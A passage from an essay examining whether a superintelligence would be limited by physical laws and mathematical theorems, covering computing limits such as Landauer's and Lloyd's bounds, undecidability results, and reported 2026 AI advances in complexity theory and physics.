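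The forecasters had a reasonable argument for some curve of this kind, though. An AI system that could do every task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, even if its abilities were no greater than a person's. The infinity would come only from the way METR measures ability. So if machines ever match people completely, the time horizon has to grow faster than any exponential. This argument doesn't support the figure of 10%, or any date that follows from it. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with a new model, which ties the time horizon to computing power and research effort instead of the calendar. The new model still allows an infinite time horizon, but it puts the full automation of coding about three years later, mainly because the forecasters now expected less help from AI along the way.

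Alexander Chislenko, another commentator in 1998, warned about the choice of what to measure, which all these forecasters had to make. People pay most attention to whichever quantity is rising fastest, and it may be the one about to peak. He wrote that they had plotted population growth until it slowed, then energy use until that slowed, then expansion into space, and had now moved on to computer memory and speed. He also recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

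### Very fast growth without an infinity

People who use these equations mostly agree that nothing will become infinite. Solomonoff wrote that when infinities like his appear in science, they usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He still thought it very likely that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years before the infinity point. To illustrate this, he listed the inventions and discoveries of the previous century, from relativity and the automobile to lasers and large computers, and asked the reader to imagine receiving all of them in a single year.

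How much of this survives when the infinity is removed depends on the ceiling K. In the earlier example, with x₀ = 1, k = 0.02 and a = 1, suppose that progress can never exceed 1,000 times its starting level. Then x reaches 100 shortly before year 50 and 900 about eight months later. It would not matter to people living through those months that the curve was about to level off. If the ceiling is only 10 times the starting level, x passes 5 in year 51 and takes another 15 years to reach 9, which is fairly ordinary growth. Neither curve has a singularity, and the two are hard to tell apart for most of the first 40 years.

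Solomonoff's reply still depends on his equations holding for most of the growth. When his community reaches a hundred times its original size, it is only about six weeks from the infinity point and has to halve the cost of computing every two weeks. That would require a new generation of chips every two weeks, or equal gains from software, and Hanson and More both gave reasons to expect trouble long before then. At ten times the original size, the cost would have to halve about every five months, which is much less absurd but still far faster than the progress Solomonoff knew. How much further growth could go depends partly on how close computers are to physical limits.

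## Whether a superintelligence would be bound by physics

Physical limits can stop growth only if the laws behind them still hold once minds greater than ours exist. A few people have suggested that those laws might not hold.

### Rewriting the laws

In the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, Damien Broderick cited a list by another commentator, Anders Sandberg, of what people meant by "Singularity". One meaning was the Transcension, in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable. Broderick wrote that this version can imply "spacetime engineering", the creation of new universes and "wholesale re-writing of the laws of physics". This is the boldest reading of the first definition, in which the laws of nature themselves change. Neither man argued for it. Sandberg called the Transcension the most dangerous version because it overwhelms people and ends discussion. Broderick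 suggested that the "remote laws of physics" might be among the few things that could still guide anyone in the later part of this century.

Yudkowsky seemed to go further in the same debate. He wrote that the world we know depends on evolution, "the macroscopic laws of physics" and mortal game theory, and that "None of these principles survive." He called a basketball in flight "hideously wasteful" because septillions of particles (a septillion is 10²⁴) move together just to trace a curve that a school pupil can calculate. He expected a superintelligence to turn the ball's matter into a computer, use a tiny part of that computer to simulate the ball, and have "an octillion teraflops" of computing power left over.

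None of this would break a law of physics. The atoms would obey the same quantum mechanics inside a computer as inside a ball. With no balls left to throw, nobody would see one follow a curve, but the laws behind that curve would be unchanged, just as draining a lake ends its waves without changing the laws of fluids.

Physicists know of one process, called vacuum decay, that would look something like rewriting the laws of physics. Adam Brown, a theoretical physicist at Stanford who also leads a team at Google DeepMind, discussed it in the podcast episode *How Future Civilizations Could Change The Laws of Physics* (2024). In quantum field theory, the masses of particles and the strengths of forces can depend on the state of empty space. If a state with lower energy exists, a bubble of it could form and spread at nearly the speed of light, and atoms might not hold together inside. Our chemistry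 would not apply inside the bubble, but quantum field theory would describe both sides of its wall, much as one theory describes both water and ice. Nobody knows whether such a state exists or whether any technology could reach it.

### Four limits on any computer

If the known laws hold, they limit every computer, whoever designs it. One limit is that no signal can travel faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A signal needs at least a third of a nanosecond to cross a machine 10 centimetres wide and about 43 milliseconds to cover the Earth's diameter, so a mind that grows larger waits longer for messages between its parts. This limit would end Yudkowsky's 1996 series of ever shorter doublings of computing speed, because the 59th doubling would have to take less time than a signal needs to cross the 10-centimetre machine.

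A limit on energy comes from Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, who showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

k_B·T·ln 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The laws of motion never merge two different physical states into one, so when a computer resets a bit to 0, a trace of the old value has to go somewhere. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it becomes heat.

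Landauer's bound applies to erasing information. In *Information is physical*, Landauer (1991) stressed that a step of computing does not have to dissipate any minimum amount of energy. Swapping 0s and 1s, for example, loses no information, because the swap can be undone. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation with reversible steps like this. It would keep its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run backwards to restore its memory to its starting state. This takes extra time and memory.

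Ordinary chips erase bits, but they use far more energy than the Landauer bound requires. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assume about ten erasures per arithmetic operation, which would allow 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule at the bound. They estimate that today's chips manage about 10¹³. Efficiency could therefore improve about three-million-fold, or about 22 doublings, before further gains required reversible computing.

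Energy also limits speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs a time of at least πħ/(2E) to change into a state that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the first. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A logical operation such as flipping a bit makes a change of this kind, so a computer can do at most

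2E/(πħ)

operations a second. One joule allows about 6 × 10³³. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't help, because each one then runs proportionally slower.

The Bekenstein bound limits memory. A sphere of radius R containing total energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc·ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. Jacob Bekenstein reached it by reasoning that if something could store more, dropping it into a black hole might reduce the total entropy of the universe, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the limit is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. The bound is probably the least secure of the four, since nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole.

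### A one-kilogram computer

Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), asked how powerful a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could possibly be. Einstein's formula E = mc² gives it 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Putting this into the speed limit gives

2mc²/(πħ) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Lloyd estimated the memory separately, by filling the litre with radiation of the same total energy, and got about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

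To use all its energy, this "ultimate laptop" would have to convert all its matter into radiation at more than half a billion degrees, and someone would have to control it. Lloyd compared it to a small piece of the Big Bang. Every computer also makes errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, which produces heat that the laptop would have to get rid of. Even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, it would need about 4 × 10²⁶ watts of power, slightly more than the Sun's entire output.

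Lloyd also considered a computer made of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus. A kilogram has about 10²⁵ nuclei, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons allow about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, which gives a total of 10⁴⁰ operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, a 2005 paper, lowers the limit for the ultimate laptop, because gravity limits how accurately any clock can measure time. The limit falls by a factor of a thousand for a machine that does many operations in parallel and by a factor of a billion for one that does them in sequence.

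A large supercomputer today does roughly 10¹⁸ operations a second. Its speed would have to double about 109 times (log₂(5.4 × 10⁵⁰ / 10¹⁸)) to reach Lloyd's ceiling.

| Ceiling for one kilogram | Operations a second | Doublings from 10¹⁸ | Years, at two years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | 73 | 146 |
| Ultimate laptop with the gravity correction, in sequence | 5 × 10⁴¹ | 79 | 158 |
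| Ultimate laptop with the gravity correction, in parallel | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 99 | 198 |
| Ultimate laptop, as Lloyd calculated it | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 109 | 217 |

The table understates how far present machines are from the physical limits because it doesn't adjust for mass. A supercomputer weighs hundreds of tonnes, and comparing per kilogram would add roughly 18 doublings to each row. Lloyd thought it highly unlikely that Moore's law would continue long enough to reach those limits.

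Yudkowsky's basketball, his most extravagant example, is well within the limits of known physics. It would perform an octillion teraflops, or 10³⁹ operations a second. Lloyd's formula allows about 3 × 10⁵⁰ for the mass of a basketball, which is hundreds of billions of times more.

### Why every exponential bends

Lloyd's limit is per kilogram, so a superintelligence could keep gaining computing power by collecting more matter. The computer scientist Nick Szabo pointed out in a blog post that this can't keep up with exponential growth either, because computing power depends on how many particles one can reach, and that number grows at most as the cube of time.

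A civilisation that spreads in all directions at the speed of light reaches a sphere t light-years in radius after t years, and the sphere's volume is proportional to t³. The volume therefore grows at a rate of 3/t a year, which is 3% after a century but only 0.3% after a thousand years. Exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate, so it eventually requires more than the sphere contains. Szabo added that real growth would probably be much slower than t³, because space is mostly empty.

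If energy use kept growing by 2% a year, it would run into physical limits within a few thousand years. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts. At that growth rate, they would use as much as the Sun's whole output after about 1,500 years, and as much as the output of a hundred billion Suns, roughly one for every star in our galaxy, after about 2,800 years. Light leaving Earth today would by then have travelled less than 3% of the galaxy's width, so most of those stars would still be out of reach.

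Cubic growth must eventually end too, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2001), Lloyd applied the energy limit to all the matter in the universe and found that it can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the universe began.

A commenter under Szabo's post said that limits this high might as well be infinite, since Lloyd could be wrong by many orders of magnitude and Moore's law would still have plenty of room. For the next few decades this is a fair answer. Davidson and colleagues estimated how much AI software and chip technology could still improve, and how many more chips energy supplies could run. Together these gains could multiply effective computing power for AI by about 10²⁴ with energy captured on Earth, and by 10³³ with all the Sun's energy. They called this a rough research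 note, and more than a third of the total on Earth comes from a very uncertain guess about software. But even if that guess is badly wrong, physics would allow an intelligence explosion to go a very long way.

### Limits found by thought alone

In the 1998 debate, Michael Nielsen used physical limits to argue that people can say something about the world after superintelligence. For example, Einstein's special theory of relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Physicists have good reasons to think that sending messages into the past is impossible, so they can predict, without knowing anything about a superintelligence's technology, that it won't signal faster than light.

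His best example is the no-cloning theorem, which two groups of researchers found in 1982. Suppose a machine could copy any quantum state. Given a particle in state A, it would produce the pair AA, and given one in state B, it would produce BB. But a particle can also be in a combination of the two, A + B. The equations of quantum mechanics are linear, so the machine must act on each part of the combination separately, which gives

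AA + BB.

Two true copies would instead be

(A + B)(A + B) = AA + AB + BA + BB.

These are different, so no such machine can exist. (The argument leaves out some numerical factors that don't affect the result.)

Physicists had known all the ingredients for the proof of the no-cloning theorem since the 1920s, and no experiment prompted it. They hadn't noticed what their own theory ruled out. Nielsen concluded that people could learn much more about the limits on future machines by thinking harder about the laws they already have. But he admitted that such limits are arguably not the most interesting thing to know, and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future politics or economics. The theorem doesn't even stop an AI system from copying itself, because the system's program is ordinary digital data.

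### How quickly the world could change

The ultimate physical limits are so distant that other physical obstacles would slow a superintelligence long before it came near them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used "the Singularity" for the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days. He rejected this view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) because building hardware and running biological experiments take time.

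Dario Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel laureate, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He thought they might achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He was open to a thousand years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, because researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times and some discoveries have to wait for others. He expected intelligence to find ways around most obstacles over time, though he considered some limits, such as physical laws, absolute.

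This argument rules out an instant transformation, but its timetable depends on practical delays that a cleverer researcher might shorten. Readers on LessWrong objected on this ground. One thought it hard to be confident that the bottlenecks had no workarounds when AI could put far more thought into them than our whole civilisation ever has. Another expected that energy production could grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI surpassed the best human experts in 2027 and whoever was in charge went as fast as possible. The laws of physics allow growth on that scale, since ten billion times today's energy use is about a two-thousandth of the Sun's output. But Amodei's point about hardware seems a strong reason to doubt that anyone could build the equipment in eight years.

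### Known laws are not final laws

All these limits come from the known laws of physics, and physicists expect to revise some of them, including general relativity at the centre of a black hole. Such revisions don't require a Singularity, since relativity and quantum theory had already overturned much of the physics that people were sure of in 1900.

However, relativity and quantum theory mostly added limits. In Newton's physics, a rocket with enough fuel could reach any speed, but in relativity it can't reach the speed of light. Classical physics set no limit in principle on how precisely one could measure a particle or copy its state, but quantum theory limits both. A superintelligence that found deeper laws might learn that it could do less than we think.

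Accepted physical limits sometimes turn out to be wrong. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun could shine for only some tens of millions of years, because gravity was the most powerful source of energy he could find for it. Nuclear fusion, which he didn't know about, lets it shine for about ten billion. Correcting a limit doesn't always take new physics. Von Neumann thought that every logical operation must release at least k_B·T·ln 2 of heat, and Landauer and Bennett showed that he was wrong. Some of today's limits may be mistaken too.

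Even if new physics raised the limit Lloyd calculated, exponential growth would soon reach the new one. A limit a million times higher would allow only 20 more doublings, which would take 40 years at the old pace of Moore's law. Removing the limit entirely would require a law that allowed unlimited energy or speed, and physicists have observed no sign of one.

New theories also tend to agree closely with old ones where experiments have already tested them, which is why engineers can still use Newton's laws to design bridges. Lloyd's ceiling for ordinary matter, 10⁴⁰ operations a second, depends on thoroughly tested atomic physics, so it is more likely to hold than his figures for a kilogram of radiation or a black hole. A superintelligence would probably obey most of the known limits and perhaps exceed a few by following laws we haven't found yet.

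### What AI has done to physics so far

By December 2026 AI had become very good at working out the consequences of known laws. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Understanding AI, November 2026), Dan Kagan-Kans describes a test by Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague. They collected 50 problems that physicists had solved but never published, each about a day's work for a leading physicist. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to get nearly 90% of them right. When the researchers showed it the human solutions to the rest, its responses attributed the mismatches to human mistakes, usually correctly. Its true score was 49 out of 50, at a cost of less than $3 per correct answer.

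A team led by Yale researchers found something similar in older tests. Of 250 answers that graders had marked wrong, only 12 contained a physics error, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. The other faults were in the questions, the reference answers or the grading. John Sous of Yale expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. He is less sure about the earlier stage, when physicists have to invent a model for something confusing. Daniel Harlow of MIT told Understanding AI that most of the work in his field is "figuring out what to do", and that he is about 95% finished before he has anything to calculate.

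AI has also contributed ideas. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reported that it helped the physicist Nathaniel Craig with a calculation in the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, by suggesting another way to handle quantities that come out infinite. Steve Hsu discussed a paper accepted by *Physics Letters B* whose main idea came from GPT-5, according to Manifold's *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*. HotHardware's *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* describes AI-designed arrangements of lasers, lenses and mirrors that outperform human designs. None of these results has overturned a known law, and even OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory concerns whether an existing theory makes mathematical sense.

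Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of whether AI could find a new law of physics. He would train a system on everything people knew in 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In February 2026 he said that existing systems did not produce hypotheses that good, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026). Researchers have since begun to investigate whether models trained only on historical knowledge can retrace great discoveries, as Spektrum's *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens* reported in October.

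In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly deduce the rest of the theory, but that it is "structurally incapable" of inventing the assumptions. There was too little data in Einstein's day to find them by looking for patterns, and nobody can deduce a starting point. The argument correctly identifies inventing the assumptions as the hard part, but it rests on a single historical case. It also shows only that pattern-finding and deduction are not enough, while the dispute is over whether language models are limited to those two methods.

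The 1911 date also makes the test easier than it sounds. By then Einstein had published special relativity, realised that gravity and acceleration feel the same, and calculated that the Sun should bend starlight. A system trained on these papers would already have much of the groundwork for general relativity, but it would still have to connect gravity with the geometry of curved space. To pass convincingly, it would have to explain the small unexplained part of the drift in Mercury's orbit, 43 seconds of arc per century, and correct Einstein's 1911 figure for the bending of starlight from 0.83 to 1.75 seconds of arc.

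Even then the system would only have rediscovered a law. To find a new one, it would have to predict something the known laws get wrong, and somebody would have to check the prediction by experiment. This could be slow even for a superintelligence. The energies at which physicists expect gravity and quantum theory to merge are about 10¹⁵ times higher than those of the Large Hadron Collider, the 27-kilometre ring near Geneva. A ring with the same magnets would need to be about 2,500 light-years around to reach those energies, so any practical test would have to be indirect.

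## Whether a superintelligence would be bound by mathematics

No experiment can overturn a theorem, because mathematicians prove theorems from axioms, statements they accept without proof, such as "every whole number has a successor". Known mathematics would stop applying only if someone derived a contradiction from the accepted axioms by proving both a statement and its negation.

### What a failure of mathematics would look like

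A single contradiction would make the whole system useless, because it would let someone prove any statement. Suppose someone has proved both A and not-A. Because A is true, "A or 1 = 2" is also true. But A is also false, so 1 = 2 must be true. The same steps work with any other statement in place of 1 = 2.

Mathematicians have found a contradiction in a system of axioms before. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege, who was trying to build arithmetic out of pure logic, that Frege's axioms allowed a set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If that set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Mathematicians replaced those axioms with new ones that don't allow such a set, and facts of arithmetic such as 2 + 2 = 4 remained true.

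The best-known recent attempt targeted Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. In September 2011 Edward Nelson, a respected mathematician at Princeton, announced a proof that these axioms contradict each other. His outline relied on a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that applies only to theories that can be described in fewer than some number of bits, l. Terence Tao noticed that the argument used more than 2^l theories. Only 2^l − 1 descriptions are shorter than l bits, so at least one of those theories had to be too complex for Chaitin's theorem. Daniel Tausk found the error independently. Nelson first defended his argument, but about a week after announcing it he agreed with Tao and withdrew the claim.

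A superintelligence that announced a contradiction would face the same test. A proof that 0 = 1 would be a finite list of steps, which people could check themselves, or with a program such as Lean if the list were too long to read. Nobody can completely rule out such a proof. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but he needed a principle from outside it, and someone like Nelson could doubt that principle too. If a contradiction did turn up, mathematicians would presumably repair the axioms, as they did after Russell's letter.

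### Why being smarter doesn't help

Some theorems limit what any computer program can do, however clever it is. Alan Turing proved the most famous one in 1936. It concerns the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever:

1. Suppose a program H can take any program and any input and always report correctly whether that program would stop on that input.
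2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out whether P would stop if it received its own text as input. If H reports that P would stop, D goes into an endless loop. If H reports that P would run forever, D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If H reports that D will stop, D runs forever. If H reports that D will run forever, D stops.
4. H is wrong about D either way, so no such program H exists.

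The proof doesn't depend on how H works or who wrote it, so the theorem applies to a superintelligence if it is a program, or a billion programs working together. A superintelligence could still settle far more cases than people can, because the theorem only rules out a method that is right every time.

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is closely related. If a set of axioms is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and could be listed by a program, then some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor refuted from it. The unsolvability of the halting problem roughly explains why. If the axioms proved only truths and settled every question about which programs stop, a computer could solve the halting problem by listing all possible proofs until it found one showing whether a given program stops.

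Gödel's second theorem implies that such axioms can't prove their own consistency, unless they are inconsistent and prove everything. In 2023 Johannes Riebel described a simple computer with 745 internal states that stops only if the usual axioms of set theory contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but nobody can prove from those axioms that it does. A superintelligence could adopt stronger axioms, as people can, but it would need some reason to trust them, and they too would leave some statements neither provable nor disprovable.

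A machine that isn't equivalent to any program could get around the limit in Turing's theorem. For example, a computer that did its first step in half a second, the next in a quarter, and so on would finish infinitely many steps in one second. It could solve the ordinary halting problem by running the program and seeing whether it stopped. This is called hypercomputation, and it would need new physics, because known limits on energy and speed forbid ever faster steps. Quantum computers don't qualify, since an ordinary computer can simulate them, though slowly. Turing's theorem would still be true if hypercomputers existed, because it is about programs. A hypercomputer also couldn't decide which hypercomputations finish, since the same argument applies to hypercomputers.

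Most of what people want from computers is possible in principle but slow. The relevant limit for such problems is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It implies that some problems can be solved in about 2^n steps, where n is the length of the input, but that no program can solve them in n², n¹⁰⁰ or any other fixed power of n steps. The proof adds a time limit to Turing's argument. A program D runs a program P on P's own text for a limited number of steps and then gives the opposite answer. If P always finished within the limit and gave the same answers as D, its answer on its own text would have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible.

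Faster hardware makes little difference to a problem that can't be solved in fewer than 2^n steps. A supercomputer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second could finish the case n = 84 in a year. Lloyd's ultimate laptop could reach n = 193 in the same time. By Lloyd's estimate, all the matter in the universe couldn't have finished n = 400 since time began.

### What AI proved in 2026

Theorems like these are rarer than one might think, because many of the limits that computer scientists relied on were unproved conjectures. In 2026, AI systems settled so many open questions that the difference between a conjecture and a theorem became easy to see.

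The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given one model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of them. On the day of the release, the blog post *Slopocalypse* said that some of the proofs were wrong. Four days later, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The results below are all better supported than that.

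#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. It has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice takes 2^n attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time, meaning at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero.

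On 26 October, OpenAI announced an algorithm that is faster than 2^(cn) for every such c. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new exponent is at most a constant times n·log log n/√(log n), which grows more slowly than n. The algorithm also refutes SETH, a stronger version of the hypothesis. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, Anthropic published its own refutation, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. A month later, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

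The improvement is tiny at any realistic size. An existing method for 3-SAT takes about 2^(0.39n) steps. If the constant in OpenAI's exponent were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the new method would be faster only once n had more than 160 digits. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new method will ever outperform the programs engineers already use.

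#### Multiplication and the Fourier transform

In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that an algorithm could multiply two n-bit numbers in about n log n steps. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found one in 2019, and n log n seemed like a natural limit. OpenAI's October algorithm takes fewer steps, n(log n)^(1−κ), where κ is 2⁻⁸². William Gasarch writes in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that outside contributors later checked the algorithm in Lean and raised κ to 2⁻¹⁴·³⁸. Even with the larger κ, and ignoring constants, saving 1% of the steps would require numbers with about 2 to the power 10⁹³ bits.

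The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, had taken about N log N operations for N samples since 1965. OpenAI's first improvement was another small one, and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he didn't expect anyone to use it soon. The November result is much larger and puts the minimum at about N·√(log N) operations, apart from a factor smaller than any fixed power of log N. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that this holds for linear circuits, where each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. An outsider has rebuilt and rechecked the Lean proof.

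#### Two counterexamples

Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that n points in a plane can't have many more than n pairs exactly one unit apart. In May an OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed the conjectured limit. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the proof used familiar tools that nobody had applied to this problem, and outside mathematicians checked it and cleaned it up.

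The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which send points in space to other points. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. By July people had used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample in three dimensions. Anyone can check such a counterexample by computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. Tao called this one extremely quick to verify.

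#### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ operations by the standard school method. Strassen cut the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by August 2026 it had fallen to 2.371. Many researchers expected that it could eventually be brought down to 2, but no further, because the answer alone contains n² numbers. In October OpenAI reached 2.25. In November it proved that the exponent can't go lower, because any circuit built from the four arithmetic operations needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions.

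The proof of the lower limit is by contradiction. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, explains that the proof starts from a different task, checking several separate lists for repeated items. Multiplying matrices faster than this limit allows would make it possible to shrink the circuits for that task below a size already proved necessary. The Lean version of the proof covers only circuits without division. That gap seems minor, since Strassen showed in 1973 that division saves nothing in problems of this kind, at least over infinite number systems.

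In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch points out that nobody has proved the theorem's limit for Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits. A superintelligence might still find a shortcut for those circuits, although this is generally thought unlikely.

#### The permanent

The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. There are quick ways to compute the determinant of a large matrix, but nobody has found one for the permanent. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent quickly, which specialists write as VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic and then OpenAI proved it on 23 November. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow gives Anthropic's bound as at least 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3). Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been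 drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares it with OpenAI's slightly weaker bound, which has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

These bounds eventually pass every fixed power of n, but slowly. With a constant of 1, Anthropic's bound is only about n^2.7 for a matrix with a million rows. The best known method takes about 2^n steps, far more than the minimum the theorem proves. Anthropic checked its proof with Lean and a second program, nanoda. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* cites a caution in the company's notes that Lean can't check whether the statement typed into it matches the one in the paper.

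VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that computers can't quickly solve every puzzle whose solutions they can quickly check. The algebraic proof doesn't settle P versus NP, because ordinary programs can do things that circuits of additions and multiplications can't.

#### Yang–Mills theory

Physicists have used quantum Yang–Mills theory for decades to describe the strong nuclear force, assuming that its equations define something mathematically sound. OpenAI proved in October that they do in four-dimensional spacetime. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, a group of experts led by the physicist David Gross was to review the paper. The proof passed a computer check, and the reviewers accepted it in November. It covers half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, which concerns the smallest possible mass of the theory's particles,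 was still open in late November.

Sorted by what they did to earlier beliefs, the results look like this. Some belong in more than one group.

| Effect on earlier beliefs | Results |
|---|---|
| Conjecture overturned | ETH; Erdős's limit on unit distances; the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions; n log n as the minimum for multiplying integers and for Fourier transforms; 2 as the exponent of matrix multiplication |
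| Conjecture confirmed | VP ≠ VNP; the existence of Yang–Mills theory |
| New limit proved | At least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions for matrices; roughly N√(log N) operations for Fourier transforms in linear circuits; no polynomial-size algebraic circuits for the permanent |

### Whether any theorem fell

None did. Everything in the top row had been a conjecture or a common expectation. The bottom row is perhaps more surprising, because AI systems discovered limits that also apply to AI systems.

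The mathematics most affected is a large family of theorems that start with "if ETH is true". For example, if ETH is true, finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances among n people takes exponential time. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 papers had assumed ETH. The theorems in those papers are still correct, since nobody has found a case where ETH holds and the conclusion fails. But they no longer provide evidence for their conclusions, which may still be true for other reasons.

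Mathematicians can also be wrong about what they have proved. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a flaw in it. A superintelligence might find many such flaws in the existing literature. Some accepted theorems would then turn out never to have been theorems, which would change our knowledge of mathematics but not mathematics itself.

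A dispute over matrix multiplication shows how firmly people hold to this. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims to have proved that the exponent is 2. If Sun's proof and OpenAI's proof of the opposite were both flawless, arithmetic would be inconsistent. The ordinary explanation is that one of the proofs contains a mistake, as Nelson's did, and the one that has passed Lean is more likely to be right.

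### Nielsen's example

In the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, Michael Nielsen gave Succinct Circuit Value as an example of a problem that no AI could solve efficiently. A circuit is a network of simple logical gates, and its value is its final output. Computing the value is easy given the whole circuit. In the succinct version, the input is only a short program that describes any gate on request, and the task is still to compute the circuit's output. A program of a few hundred bits can describe a circuit with more gates than there are atoms in the universe.

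Nielsen's claim holds for ordinary computers, and the refutation of ETH doesn't affect it because the argument uses no unproved hypothesis. Any problem solvable in exponential time can be rewritten as a case of Succinct Circuit Value that isn't much longer. A program that solved all these cases in polynomial time could therefore solve every exponential-time problem in polynomial time, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

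Nielsen also said that researchers had proved the problem hard for quantum computers, which seems to have been an overstatement. The time hierarchy theorem concerns ordinary programs. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one with modest memory, though it may need exponential time. So an efficient quantum solution to the problem would imply that everything solvable in exponential time is also solvable with modest memory. Hardly anyone believes this, but nobody had disproved it in 1998. Fortnow wrote in November 2026 that even the proof of VP ≠ VNP offers no technique for separating the traditional classes of problems.

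Nielsen's point would hold with a different example. In 1972, Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed that deciding whether two search patterns match exactly the same texts takes an exponential amount of *memory* when the patterns may include an instruction to repeat a part twice. Since ordinary computers can simulate quantum ones using modest memory, a quantum computer can't solve this problem efficiently either.

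### Limits that were only assumptions

Few people need to compare the patterns or evaluate the circuits that these theorems cover. For scheduling, code-breaking and most other hard problems of practical interest, the supposedly known limits were assumptions, and several were disproved soon after AI systems were applied to them.

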